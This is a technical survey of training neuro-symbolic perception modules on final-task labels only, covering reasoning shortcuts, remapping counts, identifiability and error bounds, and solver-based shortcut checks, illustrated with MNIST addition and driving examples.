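# Training perception modules on task success without intermediate labels

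## What it means to train perception on task success alone

A perception module is the part of a machine-learning system that turns raw input, like an image, into a named quantity, such as a digit, a depth map, or whether a pedestrian is present. The downstream part of the system then uses that quantity to produce an answer or an action. Developers usually train the module on inputs that people have labelled with the quantity. In training on task success alone, they leave those labels out, compare only the final answer with the right one, and adjust the module until the final answers are right. This can work very well, but it can also produce a module whose output leads to right answers while no longer representing the quantity it is named for.

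Much of the research on this problem comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić et al., 2018) introduced the standard example, adding two handwritten digits.

### The set-up and the objective

Take two images from MNIST, a public collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. A network assigns a digit from 0 to 9 to each image, and a fixed rule adds the two digits. The training data consist of pairs of images with their sum. A picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 come with the number 8, and nobody has recorded that the first picture is a 3. Training then looks for the module that solves

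$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\mathrm{rule}(f(x)),\,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the pair of images, $f$ is the perception module, and $f(x)$ is the pair of digits it outputs. The rule is the downstream part, here addition, and $y$ is the correct sum. $L$ measures how far the computed sum is from $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The whole expression is the task loss, and it does not include the true digits, which are the intended quantity. If the digits themselves were labeled (intermediate labels), the objective would be $\mathbb{E}[L(f(x), g)]$, where $g$ is the true pair of digits, and training would not use the rule.

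In practice the network gives a probability to each digit, because gradient-based training needs quantities that change smoothly. The probability of a sum is then the total probability of all the digit pairs that add up to it:

$$P(8) = p_1(0)\,p_2(8) + p_1(1)\,p_2(7) + \dots + p_1(8)\,p_2(0)$$

Training raises this number whenever the label is 8. Suppose the network already gives probability 0.9 to the second image being a 5. The term $p_1(3)\,p_2(5)$ is then most sensitive to $p_1(3)$, so the update pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 3. The partly trained network's own predictions thus serve as rough labels.

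A module can minimise the task loss without reading the digits correctly. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, proved that a model of this type reaches the best possible task loss exactly when, on every training example, it puts all its probability on digits that satisfy the rule. For a single example with the sum 8, the reading (2, 6) is therefore as good as (3, 5). Only other examples containing the same digits can rule it out, and in a small training set they may not. If the set contains just two pairs, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, a module that reads these four digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4 gets both sums right. The literature calls such a solution a reasoning shortcut. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) attributes the problem to the sum being only a proxy for the digits, much as a reward model, a network trained to score outputs, is a proxy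 for the judgements it learned from.

In general pretraining, a developer trains a network on many images for a broad purpose, such as reconstructing missing parts, without using the task or a named quantity. The resulting network may be a good starting point for $f$, but pretraining doesn't determine what the outputs of $f$ will represent.

Real systems often mix the methods. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) first trains a robot's perception module on ground truth from simulated episodes, then trains the planner to imitate an expert. Finally, it trains the whole system together by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), keeping the perception loss as an extra term. By contrast, *GGDriver* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, trains on an expert's trajectories and benchmark scores, without object boxes,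 maps or semantic labels.

### Reasons for leaving the labels out, and the price

The most obvious reason to train perception on task success alone is that labels for each concept are expensive to collect. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) note in their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that developers therefore train most neuro-symbolic systems on the final labels only. This saves little when the concepts are digits, but much more in datasets such as BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam scenes that ties four driving actions to about twenty concepts such as red lights and pedestrians. An annotator who marks only the actions skips most of the work. Some quantities can't be labelled by hand at all, such as how far every pixel moved between two frames of a video.

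Another argument for training on task success is that the task loss weights errors by their effect on the answer, whereas a label-based loss penalises them alike whether or not they affect the task. *Dem2TA* (2026) applies this argument to demosaicing, the step that turns a camera's raw sensor readings into a colour image. The usual scores measure how far each pixel is from a reference image, but a downstream vision system's loss also depends on where the image changes and in which direction, so a better score need not mean better recognition. The experiments do not test this cleanly, because the systems compared also differed in how the downstream network was initialised, and the method keeps the reconstruction loss alongside the task loss. Weighting errors this way is also a drawback if the module is reused, because errors that do not matter for the training task go unpenalised even when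 they would matter a great deal for the next one.

Training perception on task success alone takes more data and is more difficult. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) measures the difficulty with a problem in which each input is a set of $k$ images, each showing one line that slopes up or down, and the answer depends on whether the number of downward lines is odd or even. One version of the system trained only on the final answer, while the other also had labels for each line's slope. As $k$ grew, the version without slope labels stopped making any progress, even with 20,000 training steps compared with 2,500 for the version with them. The paper attributes the gap to the gradients, which were noisier and carried less information when only the final answer was available. The downstream part of the system was a network that had to learn the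 odd-or-even rule, so this case is harder than addition with a fixed rule.

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports a similar breakdown with digits. A digit reader with one module on top still reached nearly 99% accuracy but needed much more training. With three modules, only one run in ten succeeded, and with four, the weights barely moved from their starting values.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) analyzes how much training data a model needs when it produces an answer step by step. If the data include every intermediate step, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of steps, provided the class of possible step functions has limited flexibility (finite VC dimension). If the data include only the final answer, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and for some classes it does. These are worst-case results.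 Digit addition has only one step of reading and one of arithmetic, so it is an easy case and makes the method look better than harder tasks would.

### Why the meaning still matters

If a module's output doesn't mean what its name suggests, the mismatch may do no harm on familiar inputs as long as the module stays in the system it was trained in and nobody looks at the output. It becomes a problem when someone relies on the name to interpret the output.

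The most common case is a later task that reuses the same concepts. Xu (2026) observes in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that the error comes to light only then. In an example from Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, a model has to decide whether two objects match in colour. It sees grey and red objects in one task, then green and blue ones in another. The model can classify green as "grey" and blue as "red" and still answer every question correctly, but it will fail once a later task pairs a green object with a grey one.

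In the overview's driving example, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Because both lead to the same action, a module can report a pedestrian as a red light and the car will still stop correctly. But suppose the same module is then used with an emergency rule that lets the car proceed if there are no pedestrians. The module reports only a red light, so the car drives on with a pedestrian in the road. Even under the first rule, an explanation based on the module's output would be false, because it would give a red light as the reason for stopping when only a pedestrian was there.

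Formal verification has the same problem. An engineer may prove that the car always stops when the module's "pedestrian" output is on, but the proof applies to people in the road only if that output is faithful, meaning that it matches the real property on the inputs where the module will be used. Safety rules that block an action when a pedestrian is present depend on the same match.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), both at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, add a statistical argument in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. Checking that a whole system fails less than once in a billion cases takes on the order of a billion test cases. Testing named modules individually can take far fewer if an accident requires several of them to fail together. If three failures each have a probability of about one in a million and are nearly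 independent, the bound on all three occurring together is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$. By their formula, some sixteen million test cases without an error would support the one-in-a-million figures with 95% confidence. The argument depends heavily on near-independence, which would fail if one condition blinded two detectors at once. It also requires counting each module's errors, which takes the intermediate labels at test time that training did without.

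### Faithful, renamed and used

A digit reader is faithful on a set of pictures if it reports the correct digit for every picture in the set. The same reader may be faithful on MNIST but read cheques badly if their sevens are written differently.

A module can also be faithful up to a renaming of values, meaning that it tells the true values apart perfectly but gives some of them the wrong names. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Each image showed two coins, and the only label indicated whether they had landed the same way up or differently. Two networks, one for each coin, had to report heads or tails. Nothing in the task fixes which side is called heads, or which network takes which coin, so there are four equally good solutions. Of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 33 found an unintended one and 11 found the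 intended one, which is a quarter of the successful runs, as expected by chance.

A module's remapping is the rule that sends each true value to the value the module outputs. A short lookup table can undo a one-to-one remapping, but not one that merges values, because the information that distinguished them is lost. In another experiment by the same researchers, a network learned digit addition with the sum itself given as a third image, so it was given no numbers. The network soon read every digit as 0. This satisfied the addition rule, since 0 + 0 = 0, but no lookup table could recover the original digits.

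Whether an output is correct is separate from whether it is causally used, meaning that the final answer depends on it. In the addition set-up, the reported digits are causally used by construction, so changing the reported 3 to a 7 raises the sum by four. This need not hold in models trained with the Semantic Loss, a penalty for outputs that contradict the rule. Marconato and colleagues describe a version in which one network reports the concepts and also predicts the label directly. Such a network might correctly report the digits 3 and 5 and the sum 8, but changing the 3 would not change the 8. The digits would be faithful even though the sum doesn't depend on them. The driving example shows the reverse, since the red light is used despite being unfaithful.

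### What DeepProbLog showed

DeepProbLog is a programming language in which a neural network can supply the probabilities for a logic program. For the addition task, the programmer writes the rule for adding two numbers and leaves reading the digits to the network. In the 2018 paper, DeepProbLog learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary image network that had to choose directly among the 19 possible sums. Manhaeve and colleagues stressed that the digit classifier was "not explicitly trained by itself", since the only labels in the data were sums.

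The extended version of 2019 gives test accuracy on the sums, in per cent:

| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Network predicting the sum directly |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.20 | 93.46 |
| 3,000 | 92.18 | 78.32 |
| 300 | 67.19 | 23.64 |

The advantage is greatest when data are scarce. Manhaeve and colleagues attribute it to the size of the problem, because the direct network has to handle a hundred combinations of digits while the digit reader handles only ten digits. The results for 300 pairs had a standard deviation of 25 points, so individual runs varied widely.

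A transfer test is better evidence of what the module learned. The researchers put the digit reader from this task, without further training, into a program that adds two-digit numbers. It reached 93.36% accuracy, against 95.16% for a system trained on two-digit addition. If the 97.2% sum accuracy comes from two independent readings, four readings should all be right about 94.5% of the time, close to the observed result. The module had evidently learned to read digits rather than to produce an arbitrary encoding that happened to give correct sums.

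*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that addition over all pairs of digits is provably free of reasoning shortcuts. The digits are identifiable, meaning that only a module that reads them correctly reaches the best task loss. The original example's success therefore owes much to the choice of task. Xu trained similar models on digit arithmetic, with ten runs per task, and all 94 cases of right answers from wrong digits occurred when the product was zero, where a single 0 determines the answer and the other digit can be anything.

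A developer who wants to save on labelling and still have the module's outputs carry their intended meaning would do well to check, before training, whether the task's rule and the data allow a second solution. After training, the module's output should be tested against a modest set of labelled inputs, because task accuracy does not distinguish a faithful module from one that uses a shortcut. If the module fails the test, repairing it may take only a few labels. In the coin experiment, ten labelled examples raised the share of runs that found the intended solution from 11% to 92%.

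## Checking in advance whether the task determines the quantity

A developer can often find out before training whether a task leaves room for a shortcut. The check uses only the rule, the values the module may report, and the combinations of true values that occur in the training data. The developer goes through the possible ways of misnaming the values and looks for any that would still give the right answer on every example. If there are none, only a module that names the values correctly on those data can reach the best task loss, provided the downstream part handles uncertain outputs suitably.

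### Remappings and the counting formula

The remapping for a single digit reader is a table with ten entries, one for each true digit. When a module outputs several values at once, let $g$ be the combination of true values, such as (3, 5), and let $\alpha(g)$ be the combination it outputs. If $\beta$ is the rule, the remapping $\alpha$ preserves an example's answer if $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$.

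Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, count the remappings that pass this test on all the training data:

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \Big\}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of remappings the module can produce, and $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ is the set of combinations that occur in the data. The large wedge means "and", and the bracketed term equals 1 if the condition holds for every such combination and 0 otherwise. The total includes the correct remapping, so there are $N - 1$ shortcuts.

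The formula assumes that the input determines the true values, so that no picture is ambiguous between a 1 and a 7, and that the rule gives exactly one answer for each combination of values. Then every module that gives definite readings, and the same reading for all pictures of the same values, corresponds to exactly one remapping. We can therefore count remappings instead of searching through networks.

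The earlier data set has just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one reader for all the images. The reader's values for 4 and 5 have to add up to 9, which allows ten choices, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. Its values for 3 and 2 have to add up to 5, which allows six. Neither choice affects the other, so 10 × 6 = 60 readings fit both sums, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

Suppose the example 5 + 5 = 10 is added. The same reader handles both images, so twice its value for 5 must be 10, and it has to read 5 correctly. That also settles 4, since 9 − 5 = 4. The six choices for 3 and 2 remain. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3, which fixes 2, leaving only the correct reading. Marconato and colleagues use these two extra sums in their overview to show how a small change in the data can remove every shortcut.

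Neither extra sum is enough alone. With 5 + 3 = 8 but not 5 + 5 = 10, the reader can report any value $t$ from 0 to 5 for a 3, as long as it reads 2 as $5 - t$, 4 as $1 + t$ and 5 as $8 - t$. This again allows six readings, even though the sums now link all four digits.

These counts cover only the four digits that appear in the data. The module could read each of the other six as any digit, so a count over complete ten-entry tables would be a million times larger. Even the data set that leaves a single reading doesn't determine how the module will read a 7.

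### Reading values jointly or separately

Exclusive-or takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Suppose the training data contain all four combinations, and the network receives both bits in one picture and reports them together, so it can remap each combination separately. Since 00 and 11 both have the answer 0, the module can report either 00 or 11 for each of them, which gives four possibilities. The combinations 01 and 10 give another four, so 4 × 4 = 16 of the 256 possible remappings fit the training data. One of the 16 reports the bits correctly, and the other fifteen are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut reports 00 for both 00 and 11, and 01 for both 01 and 10, which preserves the answer but discards all other information about the bits.

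If the same reader handles each bit separately, it has only four possible tables: the correct one, the one that swaps 0 and 1, and the two that always report the same bit. The constant tables fail on 01 because they report the two bits as equal. The correct table and the swap both work, and more data can't separate them because the data already includes every combination.

For joint reading with all combinations present, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a closed formula. Let $S_y$ be the set of combinations with the answer $y$. Each of its members can go to any of its members, so

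$$N = \prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|}$$

The count equals 1 only if every answer belongs to a single combination. For the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even), each of the two answers has four combinations, so the count is $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$. When the three researchers trained a small network on this task, it did learn shortcuts.

When the task is to add two digits, the same formula gives a module that reads both digits jointly about $4.7 \times 10^{78}$ readings that fit the sums, even with all hundred pairs in the data. A reader shared between the two images has only one, because it must get 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 right. Ruling out shortcuts in the standard addition task therefore depends on the reader seeing one image at a time, as it does in DeepProbLog.

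### What sets the count

According to Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, the count depends on the rule, the combinations present in the data, the loss, and the module's architecture.

The rule that maps two bits $a$ and $b$ to an answer affects how many shortcuts exist. If the answer is $2a + b$, the four combinations have four different answers, so there are no shortcuts of any kind. If the answer is "$a$ or $b$", three combinations share the answer 1, and a module that reads the bits jointly has $3^3 = 27$ readings that fit. Driving rules tend to resemble the second case. Suppose a car may go only when the light is green, no red light shows and no pedestrian is present. Seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", so with all eight in the data, a joint reader has $7^7 = 823{,}543$ readings that fit.

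Additional combinations in the data can only remove remappings, but how many they remove depends on the architecture. In the digit example, the two extra sums cut the count from 60 to 1 because one reader had to use the same value for 5 every time. A joint reader could treat each pair separately, so it would have nine ways to read 5 + 5 = 10 and nine ways to read 5 + 3 = 8, and neither sum would restrict how it read the earlier pairs. It could read the four pairs in 10 × 6 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 ways.

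The condition inside the brackets comes from the loss, and each additional training target adds another condition. A reconstruction term, for example, rewards the system if a second network can redraw the input from the module's output. A module that reads two different digits as the same one does badly, because the second network can't tell which to draw. In the two-sum data set, 36 of the 60 readings keep the four digits distinct. One of these is correct, so 35 shortcuts would remain. For exclusive-or with joint reading, the count falls from 16 to 4.

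Switching to another neuro-symbolic framework does not change the number of definite readings. DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks treat uncertain outputs differently; Logic Tensor Networks, for example, replace true-or-false logic with degrees of truth. But when the module gives a definite reading, all three produce the same conclusions. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues therefore attribute the problem mainly to the rule rather than to any one framework.

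### Uncertain outputs and the identifiability theorem

The count covers only modules that give a single reading, but real networks output probabilities. If two readings fit, a mixture of them can fit too. In the exclusive-or task, a module could respond to the picture 01 by giving probability one half to 01 and one half to 10. Both lead to the answer 1, so the answer is certain although each bit is uncertain. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved that in systems based on probability, every mixture of definite solutions is also a solution, so two definite solutions imply infinitely many solutions.

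Some modules cannot express these mixtures. DeepProbLog multiplies a separate probability for each bit. If each of two bits has probability one half of being 1, each of the four combinations gets probability one quarter, and the correct answer gets only one half.

The converse matters more to a developer who has counted one reading. Could a module still reach the best task loss by spreading its probability over wrong readings? Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) proved that it can't if the downstream part satisfies a condition called extremality, as the overview by Marconato and colleagues explains. Take two readings $c$ and $c'$ with different most likely answers, and mix them in proportions $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$, with $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. Extremality requires that

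$$\max_y \beta(\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c')_y \;<\; \max\big(\max_y \beta(c)_y,\; \max_y \beta(c')_y\big)$$

where $\beta(\cdot)_y$ is the probability that the downstream part gives to the answer $y$. In words, hedging between readings that lead to different answers must lower the probability of the best answer. For addition, the readings (0, 1) and (0, 2) each give their own sum with certainty. A mixture gives the sum 1 with probability $\lambda$ and the sum 2 with probability $1 - \lambda$, so neither is certain.

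By the identifiability theorem, any module that reaches the best task loss agrees with the true quantity on the training distribution if the count of definite shortcuts is zero, the two assumptions behind the count hold, and the downstream part is extremal. The downstream part is extremal in DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss, and in Logic Tensor Networks with suitable logical operators. It is not extremal if it takes the most probable reading and then treats it as certain. In that case, a module that gives the right digits a probability of only 0.6 still reaches the best task loss because its top reading is right, even though its probabilities are wrong.

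When the count is above one, the task may still determine some of the values. With 5 + 5 = 10 in the data but not 5 + 3 = 8, all six remaining readings agree on 4 and 5 and differ only on 2 and 3. He and Li (2025), whose work the same overview describes, showed more generally that the error remaining after unlimited data depends on how far the surviving solutions disagree. A developer who needs only the values on which those solutions agree does not need the task to determine the rest.

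### From task error to reading error

The theorem concerns a perfect module, but trained modules make some mistakes. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) bounds the reading error by the task error when one shared reader handles $k$ inputs drawn independently from the same source.

The argument is short. Let $e_{ij}$ be the probability that an image shows the value $i$ and the reader reports a different value $j$. With $c$ possible values there are $c(c-1)$ such mistakes, and their probabilities add up to the reading error $R$. Because the images are independent, the probability that all $k$ of them show $i$ and the reader reports $j$ every time is $e_{ij}^k$. The system then computes $\beta(j, \dots, j)$ when the right answer is $\beta(i, \dots, i)$. If the rule never gives the same answer for $k$ copies of one value and $k$ copies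 of another, the system's answer is wrong. These events can't happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most the task error $T$:

$$T \;\ge\; \sum_{i \ne j} e_{ij}^k \;\ge\; \frac{R^k}{(c(c-1))^{k-1}}$$

The second step holds because, for a fixed total, a sum of $k$-th powers is smallest when all the terms are equal. Solving for the reading error gives

$$R \;\le\; (c(c-1))^{(k-1)/k}\; T^{1/k}$$

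so reading error is at most a constant times the $k$-th root of task error. The requirement on the rule is $k$-unambiguity. Addition satisfies it, since $k$ copies of a 3 never have the same sum as $k$ copies of a 4. So does multiplication.

This guarantee is weak because of the square root. For two digits, the bound is about 9.5 times the square root of the task error, so a task error of 1% still allows a reading error of 95%. The guarantee is much stronger for addition because a single misread digit always changes the sum. If the reading error is $R$, the probability that exactly one of two digits is wrong is $2R(1-R)$, which can't exceed the task error $T$. With a task error of 1%, the reading error must be either below about 0.5% or above 99.4%, and the square-root bound excludes the higher range. Wang and colleagues prove that for rules with this property, the reading error shrinks in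 proportion to the task error.

Multiplication lacks this property because of zero products, which accounted for all the cases where Xu found right answers from wrong digits. For a target reading error $\varepsilon$, the number of training examples that suffices grows roughly as $c^{2k-2}/\varepsilon^k$ for rules that are only $k$-unambiguous, and as $1/\varepsilon$ for rules like addition. With two digits and a target error of 1%, this gives a million examples for multiplication and a hundred for addition, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. These are worst-case guarantees, and a network may well need far fewer examples.

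Without $k$-unambiguity, the bound fails completely. For example, exclusive-or gives the same result when both bits are flipped (0 for both 00 and 11), so a perception module that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 has no task error but a reading error of 100%.

Wang and colleagues call their condition necessary and sufficient, but this applies to learning under every possible distribution of inputs. One such distribution repeats a single image, which is why they consider identical copies. For a particular data set, the condition can be too strict. Subtraction is ambiguous in their sense because it gives 0 for any two equal digits. Yet if the data include all hundred pairs, a shared reader must read every digit correctly to get every answer right, since 9 − 0 = 9 fixes the readings of 9 and 0, and the other digits follow from their differences. If the data contained only the digits 0 to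 8, the reader could report every digit as one higher and still get every answer right.

The bound also requires the digits in each pair to be drawn independently. Addition is $k$-unambiguous, but 60 readings still fit the two-sum data set. The bound does not apply there because independent draws from those digits would sometimes pair a 5 with another 5, which never happens in this data set. A developer who picks or filters the pairs loses the guarantee and has to go back to counting the readings that fit.

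### No task error and unbounded concept risk

For modules that may read the whole input jointly, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a much more pessimistic result, which the overview by Marconato and colleagues restates. They measure how informative the answers are by the average number of combinations that an answer in the data rules out. The maximum is the total number of combinations minus one, reached when every answer leaves a single combination. Exclusive-or has four combinations and each answer rules out two, so its value is two, below the maximum of three.

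Whenever the average falls short, a module can have zero task risk and arbitrarily large concept risk. Task risk is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the system gives to the correct final answer, and concept risk is the same average for the intended quantity. Suppose the sum is 8 and the true digits are 3 and 5. The module could give probability $1 - \varepsilon$ to (2, 6) and $\varepsilon$ to (3, 5). The sum 8 still has probability 1, so the task risk for this example is zero, but the concept risk is $-\log \varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

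The error is unbounded only under this logarithmic measure, since an ordinary error rate can't exceed 100%. The theorem proves that such a module exists, but not that training finds it. It is consistent with the bound for addition, because there the shared reader can't adjust its reading of one image to suit the other. Together, the two results show that whether the same rule and data guarantee a good reader can depend on which inputs the module receives at once.

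### Approximate counting and exact checking

There are soon too many possible remappings to count by hand. With three bits and joint reading there are $8^8$, or about 17 million, and with four bits about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote countrss, a tool in their rsbench collection of test tasks. It represents each remapping as a grid of zeros and ones that shows which reported value goes with which true value. It expresses the requirement that every training example keep its answer as a logical formula over the cells of the grid, and each solution of the formula is one remapping that meets the requirement.

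Countrss then estimates the number of solutions with ApproxMC, a program that repeatedly adds random constraints, each of which roughly halves the set of solutions. ApproxMC counts the few that remain and scales the number back up. The estimate lies within a chosen margin of the true count with a chosen probability. According to the overview, the encoding assumes that the module reads each value separately, because without that assumption the formula would have orders of magnitude more variables than current programs can handle. Countrss therefore can't count the joint readings that cause the most trouble.

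Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an exact check for shortcuts. They write the rule and the examples in answer set programming, a language in which the user states constraints and a solver lists everything that satisfies them. Their procedure confirms that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and has the solver look for another. If the solver proves that no other exists, the task has no shortcut of the kind under study. If it finds one, the developer can see which values the module could confuse.

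They also prove how hard these problems are in general. Deciding whether a task is free of one-to-one shortcuts is coNP-complete. A wrong mapping that fits is quick to verify once found, but every known method for proving that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The proof turns any such formula into a task whose shortcuts are exactly the formula's solutions. Finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard when the constraints come from a fixed list.

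A simpler test would be to swap two values and see whether the answers change. They must change for every pair if the task determines the quantity, but this isn't sufficient. Takemura and colleagues give a case with the values 0, 1 and 2, where each value must be one more than the previous one and 2 wraps round to 0. Swapping any two values changes the answers, but moving all three up by one doesn't.

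With a cap of 10,000 mappings, the solver never took much more than half a second on any of eight tasks from rsbench.

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
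| CLE4EVR (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (visual logic) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |

The exclusive-or task has one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 1. In MNIST-Half, the sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, and the reader may report only the digits 0 to 4. Two shortcuts also produce the correct sums. One reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other reads them as 4, 1 and 2. Each shortcut reads two different digits as the same digit, so allowing only one-to-one mappings in the search rules out both.

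The lower half of the table is weaker evidence because, for these four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used two to eight hand-made examples per task instead of the real training data. They also cut the Kandinsky task from eighteen concepts to eight. More examples can only remove mappings, so a count of zero would still hold on the full data, but a count of 10,000 could fall. The driving results therefore don't show how many shortcuts the real data sets allow.

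The paper's introductory example also contains a counting error. A reader has to assign values to the digits 0 to 3, and the only constraints are that its values for 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that its values for 1 and 2 add up to 3. If no two digits may share a value, there are four choices for 0, which determine 3, and then two choices for 1, which determine 2, for a total of eight mappings. The introduction gives four as the number of mappings left after 1 is fixed at its correct value. The correct number is two, because 2 must then also be correct and only 0 and 3 can still be swapped. The worked example in the paper's appendix also gives two. Four would be right if digits could share values, but then there would be sixteen mappings to start with instead of eight.

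### What the checks assume

All these methods need a fixed rule that is known and correct. If the system also learns the downstream part, a wrong reading and a wrong rule can together produce the right answer, and counting only remappings misses such pairs.

They also need a list of the combinations that occur in the data, which is awkward because the method is meant to avoid labelling them. For digit sums, a developer who draws images at random can safely assume that every pair occurs. For dashcam scenes, somebody has to annotate a sample or write typical scenes by hand, as Takemura and colleagues did. If the list includes combinations that the training data lack, the check may rule out shortcuts that are in fact available.

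A developer should search over all mappings, not just one-to-one mappings, unless the training method itself keeps the values apart. An ordinary network can give two digits the same label, as the reader that Manhaeve and colleagues observed did when it reported 0 for everything. Takemura and colleagues defend the one-to-one restriction as natural for classification, where each output should stand for one value, but MNIST-Half counts as safe only under that restriction.

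A count of one applies only to the best task loss on the training distribution. It does not guarantee that training reaches that loss, and in the coin experiment more than half of the runs found no solution at all. It also does not cover pictures unlike those in the data. A count above one does not give the probability that training will end in a shortcut, because the formula weights every remapping equally and a network may reach some much more easily than others.

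The counting methods apply only to quantities with a finite number of values. Depth and motion vary continuously, so it is impossible to check every remapping one by one, and determining whether a task fixes their values requires other arguments.

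## Training through a fixed rule, and what the module learns

Counting shows which readings fit the training data, but which of them a network learns depends on how training proceeds. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the task loss, which requires calculating how a small change in the module's output affects that loss. Addition on definite digits doesn't allow this calculation, because a reading gives either the right sum or a wrong one, with nothing in between. Developers address this in four main ways. They can add up the probabilities of all readings that fit the label, replace the rule with fuzzy logic, work back from the label to a reading and train on that, or sample readings and reinforce those that give the right answer.

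### Summing over the readings that fit

DeepProbLog and other systems based on probabilistic logic minimise $-\log P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the total probability of the readings that fit the label $y$. The network computes a score $z_i(d)$ for each digit $d$ in image $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i(d)$. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\log P(y))}{\partial z_i(d)} = p_i(d) - r_i(d)$$

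where $r_i(d)$ is the share of $P(y)$ that comes from readings in which image $i$ shows $d$. The update raises a digit's score if this share is larger than the digit's current probability, and lowers it if the share is smaller. With digit labels, $r_i(d)$ would be 1 for the true digit and 0 for the others. Without them, the module's own predictions determine the shares.

Suppose the sum is 3. The module gives the digits 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for the first image, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 for the second. Four readings fit:

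| Reading | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.03 |
| (1, 2) | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.79 |
| (2, 1) | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.16 |
| (3, 0) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.03 |

The total is 0.38, and (1, 2) gets 0.79 of the credit. For the first image, digit 1's share exceeds its probability by 0.19, so its score rises, while digit 2's score falls slightly. For the second image, digit 2 gains 0.29 and digit 1 loses 0.14. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts, the probability of the sum 3 would rise from 0.38 to 0.45, and (1, 2) would go from five times as probable as (2, 1) to almost ten times.

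This is fine if the images show a 1 and a 2. If they show a 2 and a 1, the step lowers the probability of both correct digits, from 0.20 to 0.17 and from 0.30 to 0.23, even though the task loss improves. Training on the same example again strengthens the error.

If the module starts to favour a wrong reading of the digits, other examples may correct it. In full digit addition, only two zeros sum to 0 and only two nines sum to 18, so these sums work as digit labels. Once the module recognises a 0, it can learn to recognise a 1 from the pair 0 + 1, and so on for the higher digits. Without such examples, the module may keep whichever reading it favoured early in training.

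Summing takes longer when there are more possible readings. Two digits have a hundred combinations, but 21 yes-or-no concepts in a driving scene have more than two million. In general, the sum is as hard to compute as counting the solutions of a logical formula. DeepProbLog therefore first compiles the rule into a circuit that shares repeated parts of the calculation. Marconato and colleagues note in their work on continual learning that evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, so evaluation is fast when the circuit is small.

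The Semantic Loss computes its penalty from the same sum but applies it only during training. Developers can discard the circuit afterward to save memory, but the trained network can still give an answer that contradicts the concepts it predicts.

### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replacing "and" and "or" with arithmetic. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) show that the fuzzy calculation and the probabilistic sum are the same formula with different operations. Probabilistic logic multiplies and adds, while one form of fuzzy logic takes minima and maxima.

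The choice of operations changes what the module learns from an example. With minima and maxima, the reading (1, 2) has a truth degree of 0.5, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.5. The other readings reach at most 0.2, so the rule as a whole is true to degree 0.5. This degree depends only on the second image's probability of being a 2, so training on the example raises that probability and gives the first image no training signal.

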